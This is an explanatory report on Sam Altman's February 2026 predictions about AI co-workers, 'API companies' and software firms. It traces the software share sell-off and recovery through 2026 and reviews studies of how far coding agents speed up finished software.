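# Altman's February 2026 claims about software companies, AI workers and APIs

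## What did Altman say in February 2026?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019 and co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory, according to his biography on *Frontier Models & AI*, Cisco's web page for one of his talks. By early 2026 OpenAI was a large business that sold AI to consumers and, increasingly, to other companies.

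In February 2026, Altman made three predictions about what AI would do to companies. He said that firms slow to take on AI workers would be at a huge disadvantage, that every company was now an API company, and that cheap software would be "quite bad for some software companies". He made the predictions at a conference, on a talk show and to a group of reporters, in a month when software shares were falling. A new legal tool from OpenAI's rival Anthropic had just wiped $285 billion off technology stocks in a day, according to Fortune (2026). The predictions spread widely, often without their context.

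### The terms

Most business software is now software as a service (SaaS), which customers rent over the internet by subscription instead of owning a copy and running it themselves. A dental practice that pays a monthly fee for an online appointment book is a SaaS customer. Vendors commonly use per-seat pricing, which means they charge for each employee who has an account. At $30 a seat, a practice with ten accounts pays $300 a month and one with four pays $120, however many appointments each books.

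Some of this software is also a system of record, meaning it holds a firm's authoritative data on a subject such as its customers, staff or accounts. If a manager's spreadsheet and the payroll system show different salaries for the same person, the firm uses the figure in the payroll system.

An application programming interface (API) is a documented way for one program to request data or actions from another. For example, a phone's weather app gets tomorrow's temperature from a forecasting service's API and displays it. The owner of an API decides who may use it, for what and at what price. Altman's second prediction is about owners losing that control.

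An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, files or other programs. For someone planning a dinner, an ordinary chatbot could list restaurants, while an agent could check the calendar, book a table and write to the guests. Coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex, write, run and correct software. If a service has no API, an agent may still be able to operate it through the screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would, which is called computer use.

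Together, these points explain the worry about software companies. *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises* (Goldman, 2026) gives the example of Salesforce, whose software keeps track of a firm's customers. If an agent can do the sales team's work in Salesforce without a person logging in, it is unclear why the firm should pay a fee for each user.

### AI co-workers: San Francisco, 3 February

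Altman made the first prediction at the networking company Cisco's AI Summit. Jeetu Patel, Cisco's president and chief product officer, interviewed him in front of more than 120 senior executives. Cisco said the livestream had an audience of over 18 million.

Much of the conversation was about why companies were not using the AI that already existed. Altman thought the technology's upper limit was "full AI companies", but the obstacles he listed were mundane. Nobody had a great answer for how much access to give an agent, which needs a firm's data to be useful but becomes dangerous with too much of it. Software was also designed for human users. Constellation Research's *OpenAI's Altman on fully AI companies, open source, infrastructure* (2026) reports that Altman wanted an agent to handle his messages in Slack, the workplace chat program, but found that it kept breaking his own workflow.

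PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says Full AI Companies Are Possible* has the fullest wording of Altman's prediction. He said he did not want to make "too dramatic of a prediction", but he thought that companies without the right set-up to take on "let's call them AI co-workers, very quickly, will be at a huge disadvantage".

Other accounts shortened the remark. Constellation Research kept "let's call them AI coworkers" but dropped the disclaimer about drama. Cisco's own recap omits both, which turns Altman's hedged remark into a flat forecast. TechRadar's *Companies that are not set up to quickly adopt AI workers* (2026) changed "co-workers" to "workers" in both the headline and the quotation. This is probably a mistake, since the three other accounts all have "co-workers" and TechRadar's quotations are inexact elsewhere. In one, Altman appears to praise "OpenAI" where Constellation Research has OpenClaw,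 an open-source agent that OpenAI did not make. Only TechRadar included his warning that the change would take "a lot of work and some risk".

Altman meant an AI agent with a continuing role in a firm, its own access rights and somebody to supervise it, whether it is called a "worker" or a "co-worker". The choice of word matters a little, because "co-worker" implies that the people it joins keep their jobs, while "worker" allows that it may replace them.

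Altman was also less sure about timing than his prediction suggests. When Patel asked whether companies were absorbing AI more slowly than he had expected, Altman agreed and called his earlier expectation "naive", according to the summary of the talk in Stellar Moments' *Sam Altman on the Biggest Capability Overhang in AI History* (2026). In CRN's *Cisco AI Summit 2026* (2026), Patel says that the industry was struggling to consistently show a concrete return on AI.

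In testable form, Altman's prediction is that firms able to bring in AI workers quickly will end up well ahead of otherwise similar firms that cannot, in output per employee, costs or growth. He gave no date and did not say how large "huge" is, which makes the prediction hard to disprove. Evidence against it would still include researchers comparing similar firms and finding little or no gap after a couple of years, or late adopters catching up cheaply because the tools had become better and easier to install. A gap would not by itself prove him right, because well-run firms may adopt early and also do well for other reasons.

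### API companies: a talk show, 5 February

Two days later Altman was a guest on TBPN, a live technology talk show that John Coogan and Jordi Hays host on X and YouTube. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) reported that OpenAI later bought the show, in April, with a promise of editorial independence, and that Altman called it "my favorite tech show".

In the machine-made transcript of TBPN's *FULL INTERVIEW* (2026), one of the hosts asked Altman whether software was dead. He answered that it was different but "definitely not dead". He expected changes in how people make and use software, and in how much of it is written from scratch for each occasion. He also expected both more sell-offs of SaaS shares and "big booms in software". He then repeated a remark that he said someone had made to him and that had stuck in his mind for a couple of weeks: "Every company is an API company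 now, whether they want to be or not."

His reason is less clear, because the transcript has "agents are just going to be able to write a scene", which makes no sense. The Decoder's *Sam Altman predicts AI agents will integrate any service they want* notes that he was repeating a phrase and takes him to mean that agents will write their own code to reach a service, even one with no official API. This is the most likely reading, because Altman had spent the first part of the interview discussing a coding agent and had praised its computer use.

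The next exchange makes the line sound less like a threat. A host brought up Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, who had been on the show the day before. Khosrowshahi thought that if customers want to order a car through their preferred agent, Uber should let them, even if its advertising business suffers. Altman called this "the right take for sure", then added "or I think so at least". He looked forward to agents that would use other companies' services and pay for them, and he granted that everyone would need to work out new business models and a way to share the revenue. Under such an arrangement, Uber would still collect the fare but might lose the customer's attention before the booking.

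When pressed again about SaaS, Altman said that some of these companies would be "incredibly valuable" and that others "feel like a thinner layer now", then added "but I don't know". He had recently talked to a group of SaaS companies that were rather excited. They told him that other people could now write software instantly, but so could they, and they already had the system of record. Altman found that reasonable. "Some will make it, of course," he said. The Decoder wrote that the thin-layer companies "won't survive the shift", but Altman had not said that.

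Other accounts were less accurate. In *Sam Altman Just Told Every SaaS CEO to Panic*, a post on the programmers' site DEV Community, AristoAIStack wrongly placed Altman's API remark at Cisco's summit and attributed to him a passage about permission systems that PYMNTS's reporter had written. Contrary to the post's title, Altman did not tell anyone to panic.

Taken literally, the line is false, because a quarry may have nothing online for an agent to use. A version worth testing is that any company that serves customers through a screen will have to accept AI agents as users, whether or not it publishes an API or gives permission. This requires that agents can do the work, and that companies that object either can't keep them out through technical blocks, contracts or lawsuits, or would lose too many customers by doing so. The claim fails if large services shut agents out for years and their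 customers stay.

### Software companies: New Delhi, 19 February

Altman made the third prediction to reporters on the sidelines of the India AI Impact Summit. According to IANS's *India's AI opportunity is amazing* (2026), he had come partly to talk about India as a market, which had more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users and the world's fastest growth in Codex use.

The news agency PTI has the best record of what Altman said about software. He told the reporters that people "overreact with positive and negative". Software had become far easier to create, he said, and he was "sure that will be quite bad for some software companies", but "a lot of software companies have a value proposition that is quite different". His point was that many of these companies' customers are really paying for something other than the code, though PTI does not quote him saying what that is. He came closest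 to an answer in the TBPN interview two weeks before, where he mentioned systems of record.

In *Sam Altman*, an article for the technology site Dataconomy, Çıtak (2026) includes the sentence about different value propositions but omits the remark about overreaction. The headline has only the "quite bad" half. The whole statement was mild by Altman's standards. The same article reports his prediction that early forms of superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, may be only a couple of years away.

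This prediction is the hardest of the three to get wrong, because one failure is enough to satisfy "some" and software companies fail every year for many reasons. A useful test has to include the cause and pattern that Altman implied: AI makes software cheap, companies that sell a thin layer lose customers or have to cut prices because others can now rebuild the product, and companies that sell something besides code do much better. Evidence against this would be that customers kept renewing thin products at the old price, that systems of record lost just as much business, or that the struggling companies were in trouble for another reason, such as customers cutting staff and needing fewer seats. Falling share prices are weak evidence because they reflect what investors expect customers to do, not what customers have done.

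### What OpenAI stood to gain

OpenAI released two products on the morning of the TBPN interview. The first was GPT-5.3-Codex, a new model for its coding agent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) pitched the model as something to steer while it works, "much like a colleague". The second was Frontier, a platform on which large companies build and manage agents. The hosts began by asking Altman which he wanted to discuss first.

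OpenAI's (2026) announcement of Frontier closely matched what Altman had said at Cisco's summit. OpenAI used the term "AI coworkers" throughout and told customers that "the gap between early leaders and everyone else is growing fast", repeating Altman's first prediction as a sales pitch. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils Platform to Help Companies Deploy 'AI Coworkers'* (2026) treated the term as OpenAI's own name for its agents, so when Altman said "let's call them AI co-workers", he was giving a room full of potential buyers the product's vocabulary two days before the launch. He had also told them, in Constellation Research's account, that businesses increasingly wanted an "AI cloud subscription" from a company that would look after security and let them run lots of agents, which roughly describes Frontier. Cisco had already piloted Frontier, and Uber, whose attitude to agents Altman praised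 on TBPN, was among its first adopters.

Çıtak cites figures from OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, showing that business customers supplied about 40 per cent of the company's revenue in early 2026 and that it aimed for 50 per cent. Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026) reported on the day of the launch that rivals were gaining ground with those customers. By November, businesses brought in most of OpenAI's revenue, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI forecasts IPO in 2027 with corporate revenue on the rise*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said this side of the company had doubled in the third quarter. OpenAI has also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gave its valuation as $852 billion.

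The reassuring half of each remark, like the alarming half, may have been salesmanship. OpenAI needs software companies, so Altman has a reason to say that many of them will be fine. Intuit and Oracle were among Frontier's first customers, and the agents on it have to work inside programs such as Salesforce and Workday. Goldman reports that Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, said at the launch that the company meant to work with established vendors, not displace them.

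None of this makes the predictions false, since whether slow adopters fall behind doesn't depend on who profits from saying they will. Altman also knows more about the subject than most people, because OpenAI's engineers work with some of its customers to deploy agents. But he would have had reason to warn of a huge disadvantage whether or not he believed in one, so his warning is weak evidence that it exists. Better evidence has to come from software companies' accounts, customers' renewals, court rulings, and surveys by people who don't sell agents. Altman's admissions deserve more weight than his forecasts. Two days before Frontier's launch, he agreed that companies were adopting AI more slowly than he had expected, and saying so is unlikely to have helped sell Frontier.

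## Why did software shares fall, and did they recover?

Investors had been selling software shares for three weeks when Altman told reporters in New Delhi that cheap software would be bad for some software companies. Investors feared that AI would do the work that customers rent software for, or that customers would use AI to write their own software. The shares kept falling until April, began to recover in late June, and by early October were slightly higher than at the start of the year. They then diverged, and in early December cybersecurity shares were at record highs while Salesforce was down 30 per cent for the year.

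### The trigger

On 12 January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work. It can, for example, read a folder of receipts and build an expenses spreadsheet on its own. On 30 January the company added 11 plugins, each a bundle of instructions and data connections for one kind of job, such as sales, finance, marketing or law.

The legal plugin, which could review contracts, got most of the blame for the sell-off that followed. *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path* (Ford and Reinicke, 2026) reports that investors took Anthropic's four-paragraph announcement seriously because the company's coding tools had changed how programmers work over the previous year, although they did not think the plugin itself was a game-changer. Jackson Ader, an analyst at the bank KeyBanc, wrote that sales, marketing or finance might be next after legal software.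 Anthropic had released plugins for all three on the same day as the legal one.

Salesforce and ServiceNow, which sells software for handling IT requests and other internal work, each lost about 7 per cent on Tuesday 3 February, Edwards (2026) reported in *Tech stocks go into free fall*. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, had its worst day ever. Video-game and advertising companies also fell, according to Semafor's *Software stock slide worsens on AI fears* (2026). On Thursday, the day of Altman's TBPN interview, the Standard and Poor's 500 software and services index, which tracks the shares of large US software companies, dropped another 4.6 per cent. Thomson Reuters fell again that day, Singh and Ahmed reported for Reuters, although it had just raised its dividend and published results close to forecasts.

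The index fell for the seventh session in a row on Thursday, so the slide began on 28 January, two days before the plugins came out. Investors had been moving money out of technology since the start of the year, and bets against software companies had been growing for three months. Traders also blamed funds that had invested with borrowed money and now had to sell whatever they held. Gold, silver and bitcoin all fell that week. The plugins probably deepened a fall that would have happened in some form without them.

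### The size of the loss

Between 3 and 10 February, news reports put the loss at $285 billion, $830 billion, $1 trillion and $2 trillion. The figures differ because they cover different days and different shares. The largest comes from analysts at the bank JPMorgan, quoted by Edwards (2026) in *Why that $2 trillion software stock wipeout didn't derail the AI bull*. Edwards writes that the $2 trillion disappeared "last week", but the analysts were measuring from the peak before a 12-month fall of 34 per cent.

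| Reported loss | Period | Shares counted |
|---|---|---|
| $285 billion | 3 February only | Software, financial-services and asset-management companies |
| About $830 billion | 28 January to 4 February | The software index, according to Reuters |
| About $1 trillion | 28 January to 5 February | The software index, according to Singh and Ahmed |
| Almost $1 trillion | Seven days to the morning of 5 February | The holdings of an iShares software fund, according to Ford and Reinicke |
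| About $2 trillion | From the peak to early February | US software companies, according to JPMorgan |

The $285 billion loss included financial companies that investors thought AI might also hurt, so Fortune was slightly imprecise in calling it a loss on technology stocks. The $830 billion and the first $1 trillion are the same running total, measured one day apart.

### How prices can fall before sales do

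Ford and Reinicke pointed out at the time that Salesforce and ServiceNow had not missed their earnings targets or told investors they were losing customers because of AI. The selling could still have been rational, because a share is a claim on a company's profits for as long as the company lasts, and most of those profits are years away.

The standard formula for a steadily growing business shows how much this matters. Take a company that will produce 100 in cash next year, and suppose that the cash grows at a rate g every year after that. Investors want a 10 per cent return, so they discount each later year's cash by 10 per cent a year. The sum of all those discounted amounts comes to

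value = 100 / (0.10 − g)

If investors expect growth of 5 per cent, the company is worth 100/0.05, or 2,000. If they come to expect 3 per cent, it is worth 100/0.07, or about 1,430. The price falls by 29 per cent, although next year's cash is 100 in both cases.

The difference then takes years to show in the accounts. In the fifth year the company produces about 122 if the optimists are right and 113 if the pessimists are, a gap that one large acquisition or a weak dollar could hide. At 5 per cent growth, nearly four fifths of the company's value comes from cash that arrives more than five years from now. Software contracts delay the evidence further, because a customer who has decided to leave may keep paying until a three-year contract ends.

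Ben Snider, a strategist at Goldman Sachs, made much the same point in Singh and Ahmed's report. He said that good results over the next few quarters would be a sign of resilience, but in many cases could not disprove the long-term risk. This makes Altman's prediction hard to test, because a software company can grow for years and pessimists can still say that its decline has yet to begin.

If investors go back to expecting 5 per cent growth, the value rises by 40 per cent, from 1,430 to 2,000, without any increase in the company's sales. Real companies do not grow at one rate for ever, so these numbers only illustrate how sensitive prices are to a small change in long-run expectations.

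### The argument for selling

The most specific case against software companies came from Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells AI tools to businesses and governments. On an earnings call, its chief executive, Alex Karp, and its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, argued that AI had become so good at writing and managing business software that many SaaS companies could become irrelevant. Sankar gave the example of a complex SAP migration, in which a company moves its accounts, stock and orders from an old SAP system to a new one. He said a Palantir product could cut this from "years of work" to "as little as two weeks".

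This claim doesn't support the conclusion very well. After a faster SAP migration, the customer is still using SAP. The consultants who would have billed for years of work lose out, as analysts at the investment bank Jefferies concluded in a note on 4 February. They said that services of this kind brought in 40 to 70 per cent of revenue at India's IT companies, and warned that AI would slow those companies' growth for one to two years. Cheaper migration could even help SAP by removing a reason to put off the upgrade. It could also make it easier to leave SAP for a competitor, which is closer to what Karp and Sankar needed to show.

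Michael O'Rourke, a strategist at the brokerage Jonestrading, did not think the market was overreacting. He told Ford and Reinicke that people had talked for two years about AI changing the world and had now seen signs of it in practice. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank thought investors had been too optimistic earlier. In a note quoted in Pringle (2026), *Trillion-dollar AI market wipeout*, he wrote that as recently as October 2025 share prices had implied that "almost every tech company would come out a winner". On that view, February's fall was partly a correction, and prices could have dropped a long way without investors expecting most software companies to fail.

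### The replies

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, replied on the first day of the worst selling, at the Cisco summit where Altman also spoke. He called the idea that AI would replace software "the most illogical thing in the world". He argued that software is a tool, and that AI agents would use existing programs just as a capable robot would pick up a screwdriver instead of inventing a new one.

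Huang may well be right about that, and agents do work this way today. But investors were also worried about who would pay and how much. Salesforce may sell fewer seats even if agents use its software as Huang described. Huang also had an interest in software companies doing well, since they buy a great deal of computing power that runs on Nvidia's chips.

SAP told Edwards that agents would extend what SaaS products could do without replacing them, because agents need clean data and proven processes to give reliable results. This is the system-of-record defence that Altman had found reasonable on TBPN. It is a better answer than Huang's because it explains why customers would keep paying, but it applies only to vendors that hold such data.

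JPMorgan's analysts thought prices reflected worst-case disruption that was "unlikely to materialize over the next three to six months", citing multi-year contracts and the high cost of switching. Their forecast held up for sales, but as advice to buy shares in February it was at least early, because prices kept falling until April. It also doesn't address the sellers' main worry, because six months of sales are a tiny part of what a software company is worth, and long contracts are a reason to expect bad news to arrive late.

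Bank of America's analysts argued that investors seemed to fear two outcomes that could not both happen. Investors were selling companies that build AI because they doubted the huge spending would pay off, and selling software companies because they thought AI would be so useful that nobody would need their products. Investors certainly had both fears. In the same week, Alphabet's shares fell after it said it would spend more on AI than investors had expected.

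But the two fears are compatible. Competition could push the price of AI so low that the companies building it never earn back their money, while software vendors lose customers to the same cheap AI. Airlines, similarly, replaced ocean liners even though they have lost their investors a lot of money over the years. The bank did show that the selling was indiscriminate. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson described a loop in which falling prices led other people to sell, and said that investors had begun with software and were "selling everything" by 5 February.

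### From the April low to the October high

On 24 February Anthropic announced that Cowork would connect to products from established software companies, including DocuSign and FactSet, and shares in several of its partners rose. The relief did not last, and the software index fell more than 26 per cent from late January to its April low, according to the Reuters report *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026).

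The recovery began in late June, and from July to September the index had its biggest quarterly rise since the spring of 2020. On 6 October it reached its highest level since November 2025 and was up 5 per cent for the year. Jose credits strong results from Salesforce, ServiceNow and the consulting company Accenture, along with software companies' partnerships with AI laboratories. Analysts also raised their forecast for the sector's 2026 profit growth, from 13.8 per cent at the end of March to 20.6 per cent by October. Several analysts told Reuters that the fear had been greater than the evidence justified.

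The better forecasts explain only a small part of the rise. Raising forecast growth from 13.8 to 20.6 per cent makes expected profits for 2026 about 6 per cent higher, but the iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF, a broad fund of software shares, gained 41 per cent between 13 April and 12 October. Ehsan (2026) concludes in *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* that investors were mostly paying more for similar profits. That is probably right, although the fund and Reuters' forecasts do not cover exactly the same companies. Part of the rise was market-wide, since a fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained 13 per cent over the same months.

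The fund's 41 per cent gain was barely a recovery. In April it had been about a quarter below its January starting point, so it had to rise by about a third to get back. On 12 October it was up 5.3 per cent for the year but still slightly lower than 12 months earlier.

### The autumn split

Ehsan warned that a rise of this kind could unwind after one weak set of forecasts. Sixteen days later, on 29 October, ServiceNow's shares fell 19 per cent. The company had beaten revenue estimates and raised its target for AI sales, but *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target* (Moadel, 2026) reports that investors focused on slower growth in contracts. Salesforce's shares fell 6 per cent and those of Workday, which sells payroll and personnel software, fell 5 per cent, though neither company had announced anything.

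A second drop came on 17 November, when the iShares fund lost 3.3 per cent and Salesforce 9.5 per cent. Salesforce had again published no new figures. AktienCheck's *Salesforce Aktie* (2026), a German market report, gives two explanations from market commentators. A run of technology outages had made investors think that software companies were vulnerable to misuse of AI, and fund managers were selling software shares to make room for Anthropic's stock-market listing. Silverman, in *Salesforce Suffers Stock Slide Amid Layoffs Report, Cyberattack*, adds a report of layoffs and a cyberattack. Any of these could have moved the price, and only some relate to AI replacing software.

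The fund was then at its lowest in more than three months, according to a Chinese market report, 每日经济新闻's *美国软件公司股价下跌，赛富时下跌5.7%* (2026). It was therefore below its mid-September price, which was about $101.50 according to Ehsan's figures. The fund had started the year at roughly $105.70, so by mid-November it had lost all its gains for 2026 and was down at least 4 per cent for the year.

In the first week of December, cybersecurity shares rose while shares in other software companies fell. On Thursday 3 December, Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and five other companies backed US government guidance urging organisations to switch as soon as possible to encryption that quantum computers cannot break. Investors expected a wave of compulsory security upgrades, and cybersecurity funds rose to record highs, according to *US SECTORS CALL* (Yardeni, 2026). Shortly after trading opened that day, five security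 companies were up 10.6 to 13.5 per cent, while Salesforce was down 11.3 per cent and ServiceNow 5.5 per cent.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Cybersecurity stocks surge at the open while Salesforce drops 11%* (2026) interprets this as investors selling business software to pay for security shares. A simpler reason for Salesforce's fall is that it had just given a weaker forecast than investors expected, according to *Beneath the Index* (2026), from the newsletter Der Stieg. By Friday its shares were down 30 per cent for the year, although its revenue had grown 13 per cent (Lange, 2026, *Salesforce's Revenue Grew 13%, but Its Stock Is Down 30% This Year*). Bank of America's two fears were back. Many AI-linked shares also had a bad week, after a report that OpenAI's own revenue had fallen short.

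### What prices can show about Altman's claim

Altman spoke in New Delhi two weeks after the worst days of the sell-off, so his remark was hardly a forecast of it. He had gone further on TBPN, where he expected more sell-offs and also "big booms in software". Both followed, in that order, within eight months. Software shares are volatile enough to make this a fairly safe prediction, and the fact that it came true is little evidence of whether cheap code was the cause.

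The October high is also weak evidence against him, because cybersecurity companies accounted for so much of the rise. Jose reports that shares in CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks had all at least doubled in 2026 by then. Der Stieg's table of how many points each share added to the S&P 500 in the week to 4 December allows a rough estimate of their effect. Palo Alto Networks rose 27 per cent and added 9.3 points, so it made up about 0.47 per cent of the S&P 500 beforehand. The same calculation gives 0.39 per cent for CrowdStrike.

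JPMorgan put all software at 8.4 per cent of the S&P 500 in February. If that share was similar in the autumn, these two companies made up about a tenth of the software index. Because they had doubled, they would have started the year at about a twentieth, and their rise would have added roughly 5 per cent to the index, which is its entire gain for the year to 6 October. This estimate mixes figures from different months and leaves out the IT services companies in the index, so it could easily be off by a couple of percentage points. Still, it suggests that the other companies, taken together, had done little more than return to their level at the start of the year.

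Security companies are also an odd test of Altman's idea, because their customers spent more after AI made attacks easier, and December's surge was about encryption. Investors had not foreseen this in February. Singh and Ahmed reported that bets against the shares were growing fastest in cybersecurity and one other group, but cybersecurity became the best-performing part of the industry. MarketWatch's *Salesforce earnings will give a status check* (2026) quotes an analyst who says investors first thought AI threatened these companies, then decided that nobody could adopt AI without them. If investors were that wrong about security, they may also have been wrong about payroll software that month.

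Microsoft also distorts the index. By the same arithmetic, it is about 6 per cent of the S&P 500 and so well over half of the software index, but its shares depend on data centres and its stake in OpenAI as well as on software. Altman's "thinner layer" companies barely affect the index, because many are too small for an index of large companies and others are start-ups with no public share price.

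A fall in share price is itself a kind of harm. A company whose shares have halved finds it harder to raise money, and any employees it pays partly in shares are effectively paid less. In the four weeks to early February, more than $17.7 billion of loans to US technology companies also fell to prices that implied a serious risk of default. AI can therefore be "quite bad for some software companies" before any customers leave, because investors expect them to.

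It will take longer to find out whether they are right. Reid predicted in February that even the end of 2026 would be too early to identify the long-term winners and losers with confidence. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told Reuters that the real test could come in the second half of 2027, when new data centres might make AI coding a bigger threat to traditional software companies.

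## Is software now cheap enough for customers to build their own?

Software is now cheap enough for customers to build some simple products themselves, as long as they have programmers to maintain them. Coding agents have made software much cheaper to write, but researchers who followed the work through to release found far smaller gains in finished products. The clearest cases of customers dropping a vendor involve marketing websites at companies with many programmers. Cheap code may harm vendors more by helping new competitors, because they can spread the cost of upkeep over many customers.

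### From a request to working software

Suppose a dental practice wants a tool that texts patients on a waiting list whenever somebody cancels. A receptionist types the request to a coding agent, which reads the files it can access, makes a plan, writes code and runs it. If the program crashes because a phone number has a space in it, the agent reads the error message, changes the code and tries again. It also writes tests, small programs that check, for example, that one cancelled appointment produces exactly one offer.

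At a software company, the agent would next put its changes in a pull request, a proposal that colleagues review before merging it into the main version. The company periodically publishes a release, a version for people to use. The dental practice would probably skip the review because nobody there can do it.

The agent does most of the typing and much of the testing, but somebody still has to decide what the tool should do, such as who gets the appointment if two patients reply within a minute, or whether a patient in pain should jump the queue. If nobody decides, the agent will, and because it also writes the tests, they may confirm the wrong choice. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, admits in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) that models struggle to infer what users intend, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term consequences of a change.

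Other costs begin once the tool works. Someone has to protect the patients' phone numbers, change the code when the text-message company changes its API, and help the receptionist who finds at 8 a.m. that no messages went out. If the phone numbers leak, the practice has no vendor to share the blame. A subscription pays for this work as well as the code.

Agents can do some of the upkeep. In *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, Pike (2026) describes how he and his co-founder used agents to update outdated components and resolve conflicting changes. But as the agents wrote more, pull requests piled up. Once the founders had automated the mechanical part of the review, checking how the product felt to use became the bottleneck.

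Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25 to 35 per cent of the work of making and running software. If agents made that part instant and changed nothing else, the total work would fall by about a third at most. The reduction could be larger because agents also test and repair software, but a tenfold gain in writing code alone does not make software ten times cheaper.

### How much faster programmers work

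Researchers have no agreed way to measure the gain from AI coding assistants. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures across the research, and a typical study used five. They concluded that the tools can help but that the evidence does not support a simple answer for every setting.

The best-known result is now out of date. In the first half of 2025, METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers, deciding at random whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI, though Dubach notes that they believed it had made them faster.

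METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that this time AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18 per cent for people from the original trial and 4 per cent for new recruits. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of them said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting any job that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to their reluctance.

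Programmers who refuse to give up a tool presumably benefit from it, but those in the first trial misjudged their own speed. METR later asked 349 technical workers about speed and value separately, defining value as whatever they, their team or their leadership would find valuable. According to *METR's latest AI survey says developers feel faster, but value is murkier* (2026), the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. If both answers are roughly right, some of the extra work had little value.

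*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) is a Microsoft study of the company's own engineers from January to April 2026. It used the records of engineers who never used the new agents to estimate how many pull requests early adopters would have merged without them. The adopters merged 24 per cent more than the estimate, plus or minus roughly ten points. The gain was 29 per cent in February and 20 per cent in March and April, a drop small enough to be chance. By contrast, an earlier study of Cursor, another AI coding tool, found a gain that disappeared by the third month.

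Microsoft sells one of the two agents in the study, as its researchers acknowledge, and engineers chose whether to adopt an agent. A merged pull request has passed review but may not be useful to a customer, and several small ones count for more than one large one.

These figures are probably already too low for the newest models. In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program for training AI models. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Everyone in the pilot had AI, so the figure measures the improvement between two models on one task, not the whole gain from using an agent.

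### From code to finished products

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is the study that bears most directly on Altman's claim. It follows more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, from the first line of code to the release. It matches each person who adopted an AI tool with someone similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compares their output. The table shows the gains about five to seven months after adoption, for tools that only complete the line a programmer is typing and for agents that work alongside the programmer.

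| Measure | Gain from autocomplete | Gain from agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Programmers who used agents changed more than eight times as much code and published a fifth more releases. Some of the extra code is padding, since agents tend to write more code than necessary, but that can't explain why the gain keeps shrinking from commits to releases.

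Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. At each stage, people have to turn the output of the previous stage into something more finished, and extra output is of limited use without extra human effort. Suppose the previous stage's output grows by a factor A while human effort stays the same. With the values that best fit the autocomplete results, the next stage grows by a factor of

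(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

If code became free and unlimited, A⁻³ would fall to zero and the factor would be 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59, so the next stage would grow by at most 59 per cent. Applying the formula at each of the five steps from lines to releases leaves a gain of about 9 per cent. The actual gain with agents was larger, at 20 per cent, which suggests that they also help with the later stages. The researchers call the model highly stylised, so these numbers illustrate how a bottleneck works and do not set a limit on what agents can do.

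Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar bottleneck inside companies. They used records from 718 firms up to March 2026 to compare early adopters of AI tools with firms that adopted them late or not at all. After a firm adopted agents, its engineers wrote 30 per cent more lines of code and 23 per cent more pull requests. The number of tasks the firm finished did not rise detectably, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12 per cent. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent more of the code back for changes.

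Chen and Stratton found a 30 per cent gain in lines of code, far smaller than the 741 per cent that Demirer and colleagues found. One reason is that Chen and Stratton counted everyone at a firm that had adopted agents, including people who hardly used them, while Demirer and colleagues tracked individual users. In both studies, though, much of the gain disappears before the software is finished.

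Averages also hide how much the most committed users can do. Epoch AI estimated how many engineer-hours of work each of 41 contributors to OpenAI's Codex did per day. The share of days with at least 24 engineer-hours of work rose from 1 per cent in late 2025 to 8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch warns that this does not prove that AI caused the increase.

Tests on whole projects give mixed results too. Epoch's benchmark *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) shows that AI can rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code. In Cognition's October test, which measures whether an expert maintainer would accept the code, the best model scored 45.5 per cent. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, gives agents complete freelance projects, including design work such as floor plans, and asks human judges whether the result is at least as good as a paid professional's. Fable 5 passed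 on 16.1 per cent of the projects, according to Human Progress, up from 2.5 per cent for the best agent when the test came out less than eight months earlier.

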